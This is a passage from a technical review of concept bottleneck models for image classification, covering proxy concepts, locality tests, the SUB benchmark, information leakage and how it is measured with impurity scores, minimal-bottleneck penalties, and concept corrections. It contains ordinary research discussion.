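Accuracy on unfamiliar images also depends on the choice of training images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of training images separately from the number of combinations of concept values. Adding images of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on new ones, but adding concept values and combinations did. They labelled two concepts at a time and, on dSprites, used only hearts to avoid symmetric shapes. They chose the best version of each network by its score on the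 test images, so the results are, if anything, too favourable.

They also proved that very few combinations can be enough if the network represents concepts in the right way. Suppose its internal values for an image are the sum of one vector for each concept:

$$u(\text{large, left}) = u(\text{large}) + u(\text{left}).$$

The vector for "large" is then the same wherever the object is, and two training combinations for each value are enough to predict every other combination correctly. But networks developed this structure only when the training data was diverse. This is a good reason for someone with a limited labeling budget to label a wide range of combinations instead of many similar images.

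### Predicting one concept from another

New combinations are difficult partly because a model can use one concept as a proxy for another. If two concepts usually occur together, detecting one of them is enough to predict both. Suppose that two yes-or-no concepts are each present in half of the images and have a correlation of $\rho$. They then agree in a share of the images equal to

$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

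When two concepts have a correlation of 0.9, a model that detects only the first and reports the same answer for the second is right about the second 95% of the time. It is wrong about the second on every image where the two differ, but an ordinary test set has the same correlation as the training set, so few of its images show the error.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, looked for proxies in photographs of birds and German traffic signs, where some concepts tend to occur together. For example, birds with a blue forehead usually have a blue crown, and only stop signs are octagonal or contain the word "stop". For each pair of bird concepts, they compared accuracy on images with both concepts or neither to accuracy on images with only one. The gap was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs.

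They also erased parts of some pictures. When they erased a bird's bill, the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape, and two of these predictions remained when they removed the whole head. On a traffic sign with the digits 1 and 2, erasing the 1 hardly changed the prediction for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both. These are single examples, but they show that the model can predict a concept without any direct evidence of it.

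Heidemann and colleagues controlled the correlations by generating pictures of two to four objects, using six kinds of solid shape. Each concept was whether a particular shape was present. In each training set, one pair of shapes always appeared together or not at all, but the test set had no such link. The table shows some of the results.

| Linked pair | Accuracy on the first shape | Accuracy on the second shape |
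|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere (a ball with flat faces) | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

In the first two rows, the model learned to detect the torus and used that to predict both concepts. If the test pictures contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, any two shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of the pictures. A model that detected only the torus would then score 44% on the other shape, and the measured scores are almost exactly 44%. In the last two rows, the model learned a mixture of features that fitted neither shape well.

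Accuracy also fell on shapes outside the pair. When the cube was linked to the torus, accuracy on the cylinder dropped to 77%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share features that the model no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept brought accuracy on the cylinder back to 98% but didn't restore it on the cube.

Weaker correlations did less harm. With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere began to fall only at a correlation of about 0.9, but with less data it began to fall at lower correlations. At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to the images with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 72% to 81%. This can't work at a correlation of 1, because there are no such images.

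Concepts are uncorrelated in the complete dSprites and 3dshapes datasets, so proxies become a problem only when a model trains on a selected subset, such as the one used to test new combinations of concepts.

### Which part of the image affects the prediction?

Even when concepts are uncorrelated, a prediction can depend on irrelevant pixels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) uses generated images with one, two, four or eight fixed places, each holding a square or a triangle. The shape in one place gave no information about the shapes in the others. Networks with three to seven layers, trained on 256 or 1,024 images, all predicted every concept perfectly.

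Raman and colleagues then left one shape untouched and used an algorithm to change the other pixels in whatever way would most alter the prediction for that shape. On average, they could shift the predicted probability by at least 0.4 in every network, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer ones. In images with places for two shapes, for example, changing the right side could switch the prediction for the left side from square to triangle. Training the networks to resist such changes didn't solve the problem.

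This result is less serious than it sounds, because the altered images need not look like anything in the dataset, and researchers have long known that deliberately chosen pixel changes can fool image classifiers. When Raman and colleagues instead compared ordinary images with different shapes in the other places, the largest shift averaged only 0.06, with eight places and training on half of the available combinations. Similarly, blacking out a shape changed a seven-layer network's prediction for that shape by 0.50, while blacking out a different shape changed it by only 0.05. The network therefore mainly used the right part of the picture on normal images, although an attacker could still fool it with deliberately chosen changes.

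The results on bird photographs are more worrying, because hiding the tail, for example, can have little effect on the predicted tail colour. Blacking out the relevant body part changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part.

Saralajew and colleagues traced such predictions to specific places in the photograph by building a network that computes each concept's score from a single patch, 33 pixels wide. When they trained it on the usual species-level labels, the patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often used the head to predict the colour or pattern of the body, wings and tail. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, and with these labels the species determines every concept.

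Training on the labels for each individual photograph reduced this bias. The patch was then in the right place for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but still only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Restricting a network to small patches therefore isn't enough to make it use the right one. Patches of 33 pixels also lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%, partly because the network could no longer use information from elsewhere in the photograph and partly because some patterns and shapes don't fit in a small patch.

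### Birds with one changed attribute

Erasing a body part leaves an unnatural picture. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces one attribute with another, such as giving a blue jay a yellow crown. Image generators asked for such a bird tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that could easily have a yellow crown, and kept the two similar during the early steps. They used a second model and human checks to remove failures. The dataset has 38,400 images, with 33 species and 768 combinations of species and new attribute.

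They tested CUB-trained models on the 17 changed attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts. The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly predicted that the old one was absent. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary photographs for the same attributes.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute reported absent | Ordinary photographs |
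|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Concept bottleneck model, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. It had the best score on new attributes, but still fell below the 50% that Bader and colleagues give as the chance level. A model that misses more than half of the new attributes may simply be biased towards predicting "no", so the low score doesn't by itself prove that the model ignores the picture. The separate networks are an extreme case, predicting "no" for almost everything.

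The old attributes are better evidence, because a bias towards "no" can't explain why the two standard models still reported the missing attribute in nearly half of the images. In one example, the model gave a blue jay with a yellow crown the same list of concepts as a normal blue jay. Training on the labels for individual photographs didn't solve the problem, since models trained this way detected at most 33% of new attributes.

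People had an easier task because they chose among one attribute's possible values, while these models made a separate yes-or-no decision for each value. Bader and colleagues gave a multiple-choice version to models trained on large collections of images and text. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing.

The generated pictures might also differ from photographs in ways that cause the models to make errors. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only species that a separate classifier always recognised in generated pictures. A fuller test would compare each concept prediction before and after the change, to separate the effect of the new attribute from that of using generated images.

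### When is correlation legitimate evidence?

Raman and colleagues reject the idea that predicting a concept from correlated features is an advantage, because the prediction then no longer shows whether the concept is present in the picture. One could object that a good observer also uses correlations, since a birdwatcher can be confident that a blue jay's tail is blue even when a branch hides it. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that some tails in CUB are hidden, so a model can predict their colour only from other parts of the bird.

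Whether they are right depends on what the prediction is for. Inferring the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird is reasonable if the user wants the most probable colour and the correlation also holds where the model will be used. It holds for healthy wild blue jays, but not for birds with unusual plumage or for the pictures in SUB. A model trained on a biased sample can also learn a correlation that doesn't exist outside that sample, such as the link between position and rotation in the training set for new combinations.

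Relying on correlation to predict a concept is much harder to defend when the concept is supposed to explain or check the final answer. Suppose a model recognises a blue jay by its head, infers a blue tail, and then gives the blue tail as a reason for the answer "blue jay". The inferred tail adds no evidence. If the model mistakes another bird for a blue jay, it will report a blue tail anyway, and a user who trusts the report will become more confident in the wrong answer. In medicine, the same fault could lead a model to report streaks in a skin lesion because it had detected something else that suggested melanoma.

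A model could keep the benefits of inference by reporting separately whether a part is visible and what colour it probably is. CUB can be used to train such a model because its annotators recorded when they couldn't see an attribute. The usual species-level labels discard that information.

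## Can an accurately predicted concept carry other information?

An accurately predicted concept can still leak other information, meaning that its representation contains information beyond the concept's value, which the label predictor can use. For example, predicted probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99 both count as "present", but the model can learn during training to encode other information in the difference between them.

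Suppose a model has five yes-or-no concepts, and the first, "is a heart", gets a value between 0.95 and 1 whenever it is present. The other four concepts have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, so the model could divide that range into 16 slots, each about 0.003 wide, and use one for each combination. If the other four are present, absent, present and present, their code is 1011, which is binary for 11. With slots numbered from 0, slot 11 runs from 0.984 to 0.988. A value of 0.986 then means that the object is a heart and also gives the state of the other four concepts. Accuracy on "is a heart" can still be 100%, and a person who reads 0.986 will take it for high confidence.

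### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. One concept shouldn't be enough to grade a knee well. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the radiologists' true value of the same concept. The table shows the root-mean-square error on the grade.

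| Source of the prediction | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

The jointly trained model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten, and far more accurate than the true value of that concept allows, so the single number in its bottleneck must have contained an estimate of the grade itself. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe method. They treated the sequential models as similar to the true values, but these models had a slightly lower error for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth.

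A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak too. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", which were false for every remaining image. They then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

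The concept predictor had never received the odd-or-even labels, so training did not reward it for encoding them. The leak occurs because a classifier's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so some images that are not 4s get a lower probability than others. The output for "is 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

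Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The true values of two concepts determine the answer when they agree but not when they differ, so a model given only those values can't exceed an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two outputs predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent in the data. When an extra, unlabelled output was added, it didn't capture the missing concept consistently across repeated runs, and the two labelled outputs still leaked.

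Rounding each predicted concept to 0 or 1 prevents a model from encoding other information in values between 0.95 and 1. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, created by splitting the images at random, can together reveal a lot about an image. That seems to be a different problem, because a rounded value that is always correct contains no information beyond the concept itself. After rounding, other information can leak only through incorrect predictions.

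High accuracy on the task does not show that a model uses its concepts as intended. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85% accuracy classifying images into 100 classes with random strings of letters as the concepts. This is possible because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear classifier.

### The oracle impurity score

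These experiments detected leakage by giving models concepts that couldn't determine the answer. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score that works for any model whose images have concept labels. It tests whether the representation of one concept predicts the other concepts better than it should.

The first step is to train a small network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the model's representation of concept $i$, and to measure its AUC on held-out images. Doing this for every pair of the $k$ concepts gives a $k \times k$ table of AUCs, $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. The diagonal shows how well each representation predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the other concepts.

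Predicting another concept is not always a fault. Even a perfect value for "blue forehead" helps to predict "blue crown", because the two are correlated. The second step is therefore to repeat the measurements with the true value of concept $i$ as the input, which gives a reference table, $\pi(c, c)$. The oracle impurity score combines the differences between the two:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( \pi(\hat{c}, c)_{ij} - \pi(c, c)_{ij} \right)^2 }.$$

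Each difference is at most 0.5, so the factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two unrelated concepts, and each one's representation predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.8. The reference value is 0.5, so both off-diagonal differences are 0.3. If the diagonal entries match their reference values, the score is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.09} = 0.42$. A representation that predicts its own concept badly also raises the score, so the score measures leakage alone only when concept accuracy is high.

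To test the score, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made two sets of values for five slightly correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure set, a present concept had a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one had a random value between 0 and 0.05. The impure set used the same ranges but divided each range into 16 slots, so that a value's slot encoded the other four concepts, as in the example of the heart. They also computed four standard disentanglement scores, for which higher is better.

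| Score | Pure values | Impure values |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity score (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| SAP | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| Mutual information gap | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| R⁴ | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99% | 99.5% |

The standard scores barely detected that any single number in the code revealed every concept. For the mutual information gap, this is probably because the calculation sorted the values into a histogram with 20 bins. Between 0 and 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, so all the values from 0.95 to 1 fell into the same bin.

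The oracle impurity score separated the two sets but greatly understated the leak. With the correlations used here, the true values predict one another with an AUC of about 0.58. If the small networks had decoded the slots perfectly, all 20 off-diagonal entries would have been 1, for a score of

$$\frac{2}{5}\sqrt{20 \times 0.42^2} \approx 75\%.$$

The measured score of 22.6% shows that the small networks, with 32 hidden units each, found only part of the information. The pure set scored 4.7% although it contained no leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* similarly criticizes the score for being above zero even for models with rounded concepts and for varying between training runs. The score is useful for comparing models, but a small difference between two scores is weak evidence that one model leaks more than the other.

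On real models, the score was higher when the bottleneck contained logits than when it contained probabilities, which fits the idea that a less constrained number can carry more extra information. On artificial data, smaller networks leaked more than larger ones, and the concept predictor's size affected leakage more than the label predictor's size.

### Accurate concepts and wrong answers

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also showed how leakage can make a model fail while its concepts remain accurate. They used the two-valued version of dSprites with an eight-class task. For squares and ellipses, the class depends on whether the object is small or large and whether it is on the left or right. For hearts, it depends on which half-turn the rotation falls in and whether the heart is in the top or bottom half of the picture. The five concepts therefore fully determine the class, and rotation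 matters only for hearts, whose rotation is unambiguous.

They trained one concept bottleneck model on these images and an identical one on a corrupted copy. In the copy, 75% of the training images had a grey background whose brightness was 0.1 times the class number, from black for class 0 to fairly light grey for class 7. The second model was better at the task on corrupted validation images than the first was on normal ones, but their concept accuracy was similar.

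On normal dSprites images, which have black backgrounds, both models still predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy. The second model was much worse at predicting the class, even though a fixed rule determines the class from the concepts. It also had higher impurity on both measures used by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. They infer that its concept values also encoded the brightness of the background, and that its label predictor had learned to depend on that information.

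Checking only the concepts would not have revealed this failure, because every concept could be correct and the answer still wrong. The label predictor was using other information in the predicted concept values. Schott and colleagues measured a different kind of error, in which models predicted the factors themselves incorrectly on unfamiliar images.

The model did not need to do this. A quarter of its training images had normal backgrounds, and the concepts were enough to predict the answer for all of them. For the rest, the answer was easier to predict from the background.

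### When the concepts can't determine the answer

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega designed a harsher test on 3dshapes. The task was to name the object's shape, and the only concepts were the object's colour and size. The remaining factors were nuisance factors, which vary in the images but aren't among the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues removed images until each combination of object colour, size, floor colour and wall colour occurred with only one shape. This made the floor and wall colours relevant to the task, but not the viewing angle.

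They trained another network to predict each nuisance factor $n$ from the true concepts $c$, and again from the concepts together with the model's internal representation $z$. If $H$ is the remaining uncertainty, the share of uncertainty that the representation removes is

$$\frac{H(n \mid c) - H(n \mid c, z)}{H(n)}.$$

A representation that contained only the concepts would score zero. The table gives the results, with floor and wall colour averaged. Every concept-based model in the table had 100% concept accuracy.

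| Model | Task accuracy | Uncertainty removed, floor and wall colour | Uncertainty removed, viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 45.5% | 42.7% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 100% | 18.1% | 20.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 100% | 15.8% | 40.9% |
| Energy-based model | 100% | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| Autoregressive model, rounded concepts | 29.7% | 18.4% | 26.6% |
| Stochastic model, rounded concepts | 29.7% | 21.8% | 21.7% |
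| Minimal model, low penalty | 100% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Minimal model, medium penalty | 32.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Minimal model, high penalty | 30.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the two models with rounded concepts, the label predictor receives only a 0 or 1 for each concept and names the shape correctly about 30% of the time. Guessing among four equally common shapes would give 25%. The standard model's other 70 percentage points of accuracy must come from information that isn't in the concept values. Its explanation for a shape would correctly list the object's colour and size, which are nearly irrelevant to the shape.

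The viewing angle is the stranger result, because the task doesn't require it. Removing 20.6% of the uncertainty about 15 equally common angles is like narrowing them down to about nine. The usual training doesn't remove such information either. The concept loss only requires each representation to contain its concept, so a representation that contained the entire image would satisfy it just as well.

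Rounding only stops the leaked information from reaching the label predictor. The representations before rounding still contained about as much information about the nuisance factors as the standard model's did. This matters little for the final answer but a lot for interpreting the network's internal values.

### A penalty for everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues remove the extra information by adding a third term to the training loss. Let $z_j$ be the representation of concept $j$, $c_j$ the concept's true value and $x$ the image. Ideally, $z_j$ should contain no information about the image beyond $c_j$. The mutual information $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, which is the amount by which knowing $z_j$ reduces the uncertainty about $x$ when $c_j$ is already known, should then be zero.

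This quantity is hard to compute, but it can't exceed the average gap between two distributions: the distribution of $z_j$ given the image, and a distribution that depends only on the concept. If both are normal distributions with the same fixed spread, that gap is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The whole loss becomes

$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C,j} + \gamma \sum_j \left( z_j - t(c_j) \right)^2,$$

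where $L_Y$ is the loss on the answer, $L_{C,j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and $t(c_j)$ is a target fixed by the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the heart example, every heart would now have the same target, whatever its other attributes, and moving a value into a different slot would raise the loss. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each representation. The targets for "present" and "absent" are six standard deviations apart, so the noise rarely causes one to be mistaken for the other, but it would make a code made of slots 0.003 wide unreadable. Almudévar and colleagues call the result a minimal concept bottleneck model.

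On 3dshapes, even the low penalty removed all the measured information about the viewing angle. The high penalty also removed the information about floor and wall colours, and task accuracy fell to 30.1%, almost the same as with rounded concepts. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop isn't a flaw, since the concepts never contained enough information to identify the shape. They are right if the model is meant to explain its answers through its concepts.

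The low penalty gives 100% task accuracy and leaves almost no trace of the nuisance factors, but most of the answer must still have been leaking, because concept values alone allow only about 30% accuracy. A network can encode the shape directly from the picture without using the floor or wall. Any one shape presumably occurs with most floor colours and most wall colours, so encoding it reveals little about either. The gap between 100% and 30% is therefore better evidence of leakage than the measurements of nuisance factors, which missed the leak that mattered most.

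Extra information was harder to remove with photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard model reduced uncertainty about attributes outside its concept set by 18.5%, and the minimal model with the highest penalty still reduced it by 17.6%. On the bird photographs of CUB, the figure fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, while task accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that images with a lot of variation need more capable networks. Their penalties were also at least ten times weaker on photographs than on 3dshapes, which could explain part of the difference.

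Outside synthetic data, nuisance factors usually have no labels, so nobody can measure their leakage directly. Almudévar and colleagues therefore checked whether scores that need only concept labels rank models in the same order as direct measurements of nuisance leakage. The oracle impurity score had a rank correlation with those measurements of between 0.81 and 0.90 on four datasets and 0.66 on the fifth. This is good support for using the score to compare models, despite its faults.

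### Measuring leakage about the answer

The oracle impurity score compares concepts only with one another, so it can miss a representation that encodes the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses two scores based on mutual information to cover both cases. Interconcept leakage is present when the representation of one concept contains more about another concept than its true value does:

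$$I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j).$$

Concepts-task leakage is present when the representation contains more about the answer $y$ than the true value does:

$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y).$$

In the 3dshapes test, an object's true colour gives almost no information about its shape. A representation of colour that identified the shape exactly would contain up to 2 bits about it, enough to choose among four equally common shapes. Concepts-task leakage would therefore be high even if the representation contained no information about the floor, wall or viewing angle. Mutual information is hard to estimate when a representation consists of many numbers, so these scores are most reliable for models with a single number per concept.

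The paper found pairs of models on dSprites and 3dshapes that had the same concept and task accuracy but leaked very different amounts of information. It also found leakage in concept embedding models at every setting tested. It traces leakage to four causes: too little weight on the concept loss, representations with too much capacity, missing concepts, and a label predictor that can't compute the answer from the concepts.

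Leakage can also occur when the label predictor is too simple for the task. For example, one of the dSprites tasks from Kazhdan and colleagues has the rule "a heart or a large object, but not both", which a linear label predictor can't compute from shape and size even if every concept is correct. Joint training can then lower the loss by making the concept predictor encode the answer. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, this fault lowers task accuracy and increases leakage, just as a missing concept does, so the two can't be distinguished from the scores. Replacing the linear label predictor with a small network is an easy way to check which one is responsible.

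A missing concept is harder to fix. The paper finds that a stronger concept loss isn't generally enough to prevent leakage in that case. If nobody can supply labels for more concepts, it recommends concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from penalising all the information that the concept layer contains about the image. The paper tests this on photographs of birds, animals and everyday objects. On the birds, the penalty lowered the oracle impurity score of one kind of concept embedding model from 8.7% to about 6.1% and raised its task accuracy from 75.9% to between 77% and 78%. Removing half of the concepts at random raised the model's impurity to 18.3% without the penalty and about 14% with it, which fits the view that missing concepts encourage leakage.

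The improvement in accuracy seems to contradict the cost that Almudévar and colleagues found, but the two penalties differ. The information in a representation about the image has two parts:

$$I(z_j; x) = I(z_j; c_j) + I(z_j; x \mid c_j).$$

The first part is the concept and the second is everything else. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second part, while Galliamov and colleagues penalise the sum and rely on the other losses to preserve the concept. The usual 112 bird concepts are nearly enough to identify the species, so removing leakage there should reduce species accuracy only slightly.

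Galliamov and colleagues found that some standard models contained less information about the image than the same models trained with the penalty. The penalty is meant to reduce that information, so it is unclear why leakage fell. The impurity they list for a standard joint model on birds, 4.69 ± 0.43, is also identical to the 2023 result for the artificial pure values, and the companion score next to it matches too. That baseline is therefore doubtful, though the improvements on other models don't depend on it.

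### Is some leakage worth having?

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who was also first author of the paper that introduced the oracle impurity score, argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. His argument starts from missing concepts, since labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. If the concepts don't determine the answer, a model without leakage can't be accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because it is easier to interpret.

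He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part $\bar{c}_i$ that a correction replaces and a remainder $r_i$ that it leaves alone, and let $r$ be all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the remainders contain whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts:

$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c).$$

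The second, localisation, is that each concept's own contribution to the answer stays in its replaceable part:

$$I(y; \bar{c}_i \mid r_i, \hat{c}_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ stands for all the other concepts. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the answer computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The label predictor can then rely on the concepts, and the remainders only need to supply what is missing.

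He tested this on bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The model also had 500 units without concept labels, which could carry any information. The table compares it with an independently trained model that had no such units.

| Measure | With 500 extra units | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the models' linear label predictors. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of the five with the model without leakage, although it had 522 inputs. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0. He asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the model without leakage does.

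The five largest weights are only part of the calculation. The extra units raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so together they must determine many of the answers, even if each has a small weight. A user who sees the 22 concepts can't tell which answers those are.

The definition of benign leakage also allows concepts that explain almost nothing. In the 3dshapes test, a model could store the object's shape in the remainders and keep colour and size in their own places. That would satisfy the first condition and roughly satisfy the second, because colour and size contribute so little to the answer. The model would be 100% accurate on the concepts and the task, even though the concepts would not be the reason for its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such objections that a model without leakage would offer the same partial explanation and be less accurate. But people could at least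 tell from that model's low accuracy that important concepts were missing.

He accepts that leakage can encourage shortcuts, such as using the background, but sets this worry aside as a general problem of neural networks. The experiment with grey backgrounds makes that hard to accept. An ordinary network might well have learned the same shortcut, but a label predictor that received only the correct concept values could not have used it, and this protection is a main reason to build a bottleneck. He also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing.

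His case is strongest for information that has its own place in the model, such as an extra channel beside the concepts. People can see that channel and test how much the answer changes without it. They can't do either with information hidden in the decimals of "is a heart". Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding a channel doesn't by itself keep other information out of the concepts, so the concepts would still need their own penalty. Almudévar and colleagues propose this combination as future work, with an extra representation for whatever the concepts leave out and the penalty still applied to every concept.

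## Does correcting the concepts improve the final prediction?

Correcting a concept replaces its predicted value with the true one, which removes any leaked information the predicted value contained. If the label predictor relied on that information, the correction can make the final prediction worse.

### How to correct a concept

Suppose a model gives an image of a heart a probability of 0.4 for the concept "is a heart". If the label predictor takes probabilities, the corrected value is 1. If it takes logits, the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues sets the corrected value to the 95th percentile of the training logits when the concept is present and the 5th when it is absent. If those percentiles are 5 and −6, the heart's logit goes from −0.4 to 5, a probability of 0.993.

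This rule can fail for rare concepts. If each of the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites were a separate yes-or-no concept, each concept would be present in only 3% of images. An accurate detector would give those images the top 3% of logits, so the 95th-percentile logit would come from an image without the concept. Correcting the concept to "present" would then insert a logit that indicates it is absent.

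For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept. They did not correct a concept if the relevant part of the bird wasn't visible. They called their results optimistic because they assumed people never make mistakes when correcting concepts.

The benefit of corrections also depended on the training method. On knee X-rays, the independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, but it was slightly worse than the others without corrections. This makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. For reasons Koh and colleagues couldn't explain, corrections also helped less with a linear label predictor than with a three-layer one, although the two versions were about equally accurate beforehand.

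### Similar accuracy, opposite results

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested concept corrections on two jointly trained models, using the two-valued version of dSprites and their eight-class task. One model passed probabilities to its label predictor and the other passed logits. Before the corrections, the two had fairly similar concept and task accuracy, with the logit model slightly ahead. The researchers then set randomly chosen concepts to their true values, using the percentile rule for the logits. Task accuracy rose in the probability model but fell considerably in the logit model, which also had higher impurity scores.

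Most of these corrections probably confirmed values that were already right, since models on this version of dSprites can predict about 99% of the concepts correctly. The damage must then have come mainly from changing the logits themselves. If the label predictor uses differences between logits that all mean "present", setting them all to the 95th percentile removes information the predictor needs.

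The percentile rule could also have been at fault. To check, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two logit models with the same concept predictor but different label predictors, one with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and the other with 8 and 4. Concept accuracy was similar, and the larger model was about 4 percentage points better at the task. Corrections improved the larger model but harmed the smaller one, which had higher impurity scores. The percentile rule therefore isn't always harmful. But the models differed in size as well as impurity, so the experiment doesn't prove that impurity caused the harm.

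### Robots with a known labelling rule

Skirzyński and colleagues used their robot generator to study corrections on a task where they knew exactly how the concepts determine the answer. The model has to decide whether a robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points to the robot's score, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. The generator then subtracts 16.5 to make the two types equally common, and draws the type at random with

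$$\Pr(\text{Glorp}) = \sigma(4.2 \times \text{score}).$$

Only 8% of robots have a score between −0.5 and 0.5, and these get the type their score favours 89% of the time. For the other robots, the figure is above 99%.

The standard model's seven concepts were all the features in the rule except elbows. For comparison, an ordinary network was 88% accurate. The table shows the concept model's accuracy with each source of corrections. In each case, a selection rule picked the robots and concepts for which a correction was most likely to change the answer.

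| Source of corrections | No corrections | Up to one concept per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% accurate | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

Correcting one concept per robot provided nearly all of the improvement, because most of the errors came from knees, which the detector recognised no better than chance.

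The known rule makes it possible to calculate how much this should matter. Knees affect the best guess only when a robot has flat feet and exactly three of the five features worth 6 points, or pointy feet and exactly two of them. If all body parts vary independently, this covers 31% of robots. For example, a robot with flat feet, three such features and no elbows has a score of 1.5 without knees and −1.5 with them. If the knee value is no better than a coin toss, the model is right on only half of these robots, so its overall accuracy should be

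$$0.6875 + 0.3125 \times 0.5 = 84.4\%.$$

The measured accuracy was 84.5%. With the true value for knees, the same calculation gives a maximum of 93.0%, because the model still has no concept for elbows. A model that ignored knees could reach 91.3%. Most of the improvement from 84.5% to 92.0% therefore came from removing errors caused by a useless knee detector, and only a small part came from information about knees.

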